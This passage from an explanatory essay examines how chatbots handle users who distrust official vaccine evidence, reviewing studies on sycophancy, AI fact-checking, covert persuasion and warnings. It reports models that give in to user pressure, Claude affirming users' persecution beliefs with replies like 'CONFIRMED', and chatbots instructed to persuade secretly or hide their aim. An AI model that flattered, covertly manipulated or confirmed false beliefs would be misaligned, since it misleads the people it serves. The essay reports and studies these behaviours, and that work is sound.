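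The model should therefore concede that staff first counted ten deaths, and that the change deserves an explanation. It shouldn't concede that the vaccine certainly killed ten children. "Possible" in this review means that another cause may be equally likely, and the staff called no case certain. In CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, Scott argues that the review doesn't support Prasad's memo, but accepts that fatal myocarditis after vaccination is "rare but real". The user would be right about the first count and about the possibility of deaths, but would still have no good evidence of thousands of deaths.

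### Conceding to an argument but not to insistence

A model can use likelihood ratios to tell a good objection from a stubborn one. A user who repeats a claim more forcefully would probably do so whether or not it was true, so the repetition has a ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change the model's view. Some models change their view anyway, as Hedrih reported. A new fact, or a flaw the user finds in the model's evidence, can have a much higher ratio, even if the user is rude.

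| What the user says next | What it adds | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| "You're wrong. Everyone knows they hid it." | Nothing new | Keep its conclusion and ask what the claim rests on |
| "The French study compared healthier people with sicker ones." | A real weakness in the evidence | Agree, and explain what the study can still show |
| "FDA staff counted ten deaths at first." | A fact the model had missed | Correct itself and say how much this changes |
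| "My brother got myocarditis four days after his second dose in 2021." | A case that fits a known risk | Accept that the vaccine probably caused it |

A cautious model could get the last row wrong by telling her only that one event following another doesn't prove a cause. By Scott's figures, about 38 people per million aged 12 to 39 developed myocarditis in the week after a second dose of the original vaccine, and fewer than 2 would have developed it anyway. If her brother was in that age group, the chance that the vaccine caused his illness was roughly 36 in 38, or 95%. If his illness had followed a 2024–25 dose, when the rate was about the same as without vaccination, the model would have much less reason to blame the vaccine. His illness doesn't change the overall rate in either case, because that rate already includes people like him.

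Developers could build this test into the model. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote 60 disputes between two people, one of whom was the user. They let the model consult a copy of itself that didn't know which person was the user. The model's verdicts then matched those of a model that had never known who the user was.

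In the vaccine conversation, the model could send a copy of itself the evidence and the user's latest argument, leaving out her label for the official position, her annoyance and the number of times she had objected. The model should concede if the copy changed its conclusion. If only the model in the conversation changed its conclusion, it would probably be giving in to pressure. The researchers tested personal disputes, so the method may work less well in long arguments about facts. A copy also has the same gaps in knowledge as the model, and without the FDA emails it would have rejected the user's correct claim about the ten deaths just as firmly.

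## Does repeated use strengthen or weaken people's own judgement?

A model that accepts good objections and resists mere insistence may leave a user with an accurate belief at the end of one conversation. But people use chatbots repeatedly, and correcting one belief may not improve their judgement. A user who learns how common myocarditis is knows more about the vaccines, but she may be no better at judging next month's rumour about a new drug. The debunking experiments didn't test this by asking participants to judge a mixture of new true and false claims.

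### A month of checking news with an AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 British and American adults for four weeks, with sessions at the start, in the middle and at the end. In each session, participants judged which of four headlines with photographs were real. Two were genuine and two were AI-generated. They then discussed the same four items with GPT-4o, which had Google search results and instructions to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

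| When participants judged the news | Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI | Same items before the conversation | +21.3 |
| At the start of a session, without the AI | Last session and first session | −6.8 (not significant) |
| At the end of a session, without the AI | Last session and first session | −15.3 |

The AI helped a great deal while it was available. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with a right answer almost always kept it.

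The middle row is the best measure of lasting skill, because participants had last talked to the study's AI two weeks earlier. The true change could plausibly be from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. This is fairly good evidence that a month of help taught people little, but not that it did lasting harm.

The larger fall at the end of sessions is harder to interpret because the study had no group that did the same tasks without an AI. Participants' accuracy on fabricated items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. Boredom by the third session doesn't easily explain this, because bored people who were guessing should have done worse on both, and people who had become more willing to believe everything should have done better on the real items. Rani and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI to check for fakes and became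 less vigilant themselves. That would explain the pattern, but so would harder fakes in the last session.

The AI was also unusually reliable because the researchers had tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. Participants therefore had no chance to learn when to doubt it. They expressed more agreement with the AI in their messages as the weeks passed, which is a sensible response to a source that is always right.

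Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as sceptics who came to trust the AI, and some of these said it had taught them to spot false news, although the group as a whole had not improved. Another participant admitted being "fairly passive" because the AI did the checking. The researchers quote this person as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence, so their categories are not very reliable.

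They also looked for ways of talking that might teach more. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do worse during the conversation but better afterwards on new fabricated items (the correlation with later performance was 0.29). This would fit Danry's earlier finding that questions helped people spot flawed reasoning. But guiding questions correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with accuracy before the conversations, so the AI may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

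As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study with a comparison group. Rani and colleagues cite research in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool, which makes a loss of skill more plausible. But reading medical images is a different task from judging a claim about a cover-up, where much of the skill is deciding whom to believe.

### Slow influence and open argument

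Repeated use might also change people's opinions without their noticing, if a chatbot repeated the same slant across many ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

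Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect would probably fade. If it faded as quickly as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still roughly four times the effect of the covert argument.

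The result is reassuring about hidden propaganda, but it has more than one possible explanation. People may pay little attention to political remarks in a conversation about something else, or the policy may rarely have come up. Someone who asks about vaccines every week would give a slanted chatbot many more opportunities to influence them. This chatbot also argued against people's views, so the experiment can't show what happens when a sycophantic chatbot supports those views for eight weeks.

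Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an open attempt at persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. This absence is some evidence against large effects, but a shift of one point would be very hard to detect outside an experiment.

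A user who asks for unbiased evidence about vaccines has chosen to discuss the subject at length, so in that respect her conversation is closer to the open one, which had the large effect. A chatbot's answer to her direct question therefore probably matters more than any slant in its other replies.

### What happens in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

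The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each conversation that passed an initial filter. For distorted beliefs, a mild case might be failing to correct a mistaken statistic. In a moderate case, Claude supports a questionable belief or gives biased information, and in a severe case, it confirms a delusion or makes something up. The flattering reply to the vaccine user would probably count as moderate.

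| What the researchers looked for | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in a mental health crisis | 1 in 300 |

BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that severe potential for distorted actions, where users hand over many personal decisions, was rarer, at 1 in 6,000.

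About 40% of the use included in these averages was computer programming, which carried little risk. Around 5% of conversations about health, and 5% of those about society and culture, had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. A user who suspects a cover-up is likely to be discussing one of these two subjects.

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with them, and it rarely invented facts. In some severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built further suspicions on its answer. Some then ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected, and most of these users showed no regret in the conversation.

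The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as a match. Severe belief distortion was also so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the severe cases. The model also had to classify beliefs as true or false. One of its examples of a severe case was Claude telling a user "you're right about the government plot", which would have been an accurate reply to someone who suspected the CIA of running MK-Ultra.

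Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone's judgement over time. They found users who seemed dependent, including some who asked whether to shower or eat first, but these people may have been struggling before they began using Claude. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be newer models, a change in who left ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

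Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. They also gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below-average ratings when they had acted against their own values. People apparently notice when a message Claude wrote for them damages a relationship, but they have no similar signal when Claude leaves them with a false belief. Ratings are therefore a poor way to find the conversations that matter most for distrustful users.

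### Warnings about persuasion

A short warning might help users judge what a chatbot tells them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with an AI that tried to change their minds, either GPT-4.1 on housing policy or Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions.

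Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%. But people without a warning moved by roughly 8 points on average on a 100-point scale, and the reduction was only about 2 points, so the 48% figure depends partly on how the researchers averaged across topics. In the Grok experiment, telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

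*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar effect from disclosing a chatbot's instructions in a study of 1,500 British adults. The chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points when participants saw no notice, by 13.1 points when a label identified the chatbot as AI, and by only 6.3 points when they also saw its instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

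The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to make sure people know this, but the experiment suggests knowing a chatbot's aim matters more. People who saw the instructions argued back more and had slightly longer conversations, so they seem to have examined the arguments instead of ignoring them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, and that a campaign could lie about its instructions.

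Neither study tested how a warning affects people when the AI is accurate. Suppose an accurate chatbot moves people 12 points towards the truth and a misleading one moves them 12 points away, which is close to what happened in the experiments where an AI argued for and against conspiracy theories. If nine chatbots in ten are accurate, people move 9.6 points towards the truth on average. A warning that halves the effect of every chatbot cuts this to 4.8 points. It reduces the harm from the misleading chatbot but leaves people with less accurate beliefs on average. A warning improves judgement only if people discount misleading arguments more than sound ones.

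The closest evidence comes from *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues found that a notice about the AI's aim didn't clearly weaken the debunking dialogue. Warnings may weaken a dialogue less when the evidence clearly supports one side. But this notice was also milder, since it didn't say that the AI might mislead people or present facts selectively. No study appears to have tested the same warning with both accurate and misleading chatbots.

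### Tools for checking answers

Giving users a way to check an answer could make their doubt more selective than a general warning would. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

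One group of participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors. A second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither tool. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical. The assistant was also always wrong, so any tool that made people more suspicious would have looked useful. A better test would mix true and false answers and measure whether people still believed the true ones. It would also use claims less obviously false than the one about ginger, since people who already doubt a claim have more reason to check it.

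A distrustful user would also ask who decides what counts as evidence for any such button. If the button relies on the health agencies, she has no more reason to accept its verdict than theirs. If the chatbot's developer runs it, the company is checking its own product. A link to a study she can read helps her judge the claim more than a verdict does.

### A few companies instead of many institutions

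Even accurate chatbots could leave the public dependent on a handful of companies. People used to get information from many newspapers, doctors, libraries and agencies, which made different mistakes. Suppose 20 newspapers with equal readerships each shift their readers' opinions by 1 point, in unrelated directions. The shifts mostly cancel out, and average opinion typically moves by about 0.2 points. If everyone instead uses one chatbot that shifts them all by 1 point in the same direction, average opinion moves by 1 point. An effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found could therefore matter more if most people relied on the same source.

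Outsiders would also find it hard to discover such a slant. Anthropic acknowledges that independent researchers must choose between analyses published by AI companies, often on questions the companies chose, and public datasets that may not represent ordinary use. In a useful trial in spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data, but the company still controls access. A US court could order the Food and Drug Administration to release its vaccine files under a law that gives the public a right to government records, but the public has no similar right to see how a company trained its model to discuss vaccines.

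The reply to this worry is that chatbots can make people less dependent on any one authority. Before chatbots, a user without a trusted doctor may have had only an agency's website and her friends' posts. A chatbot can find a French study of death rates, explain it in plain language and answer her objections within minutes. She can then read the study herself or ask a competing model what is wrong with it.

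The strength of this reply depends on whether people use chatbots to reach other sources or to avoid looking at them. Some of Rani's participants let the AI do the checking, and about half of the people offered Liao and Sundar's optional button didn't click it. Asking a second chatbot helps less than asking an independent expert, because competing models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

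Losing some skills may not matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They make an exception for skills people need to see the world accurately, and judging evidence is one of these. It may also be harder to notice when a chatbot has left out an important study than when a navigation system has given wrong directions, because a driver finds out when the road ends and the chatbot's user may never find out.

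The same chatbot can make one person more independent and another less so. Someone who relied on a single anti-vaccine website gains a great deal from a chatbot that shows her other evidence. But if a person who used to read two newspapers and question her doctor now asks only the chatbot, she has fewer ways to notice a mistake.
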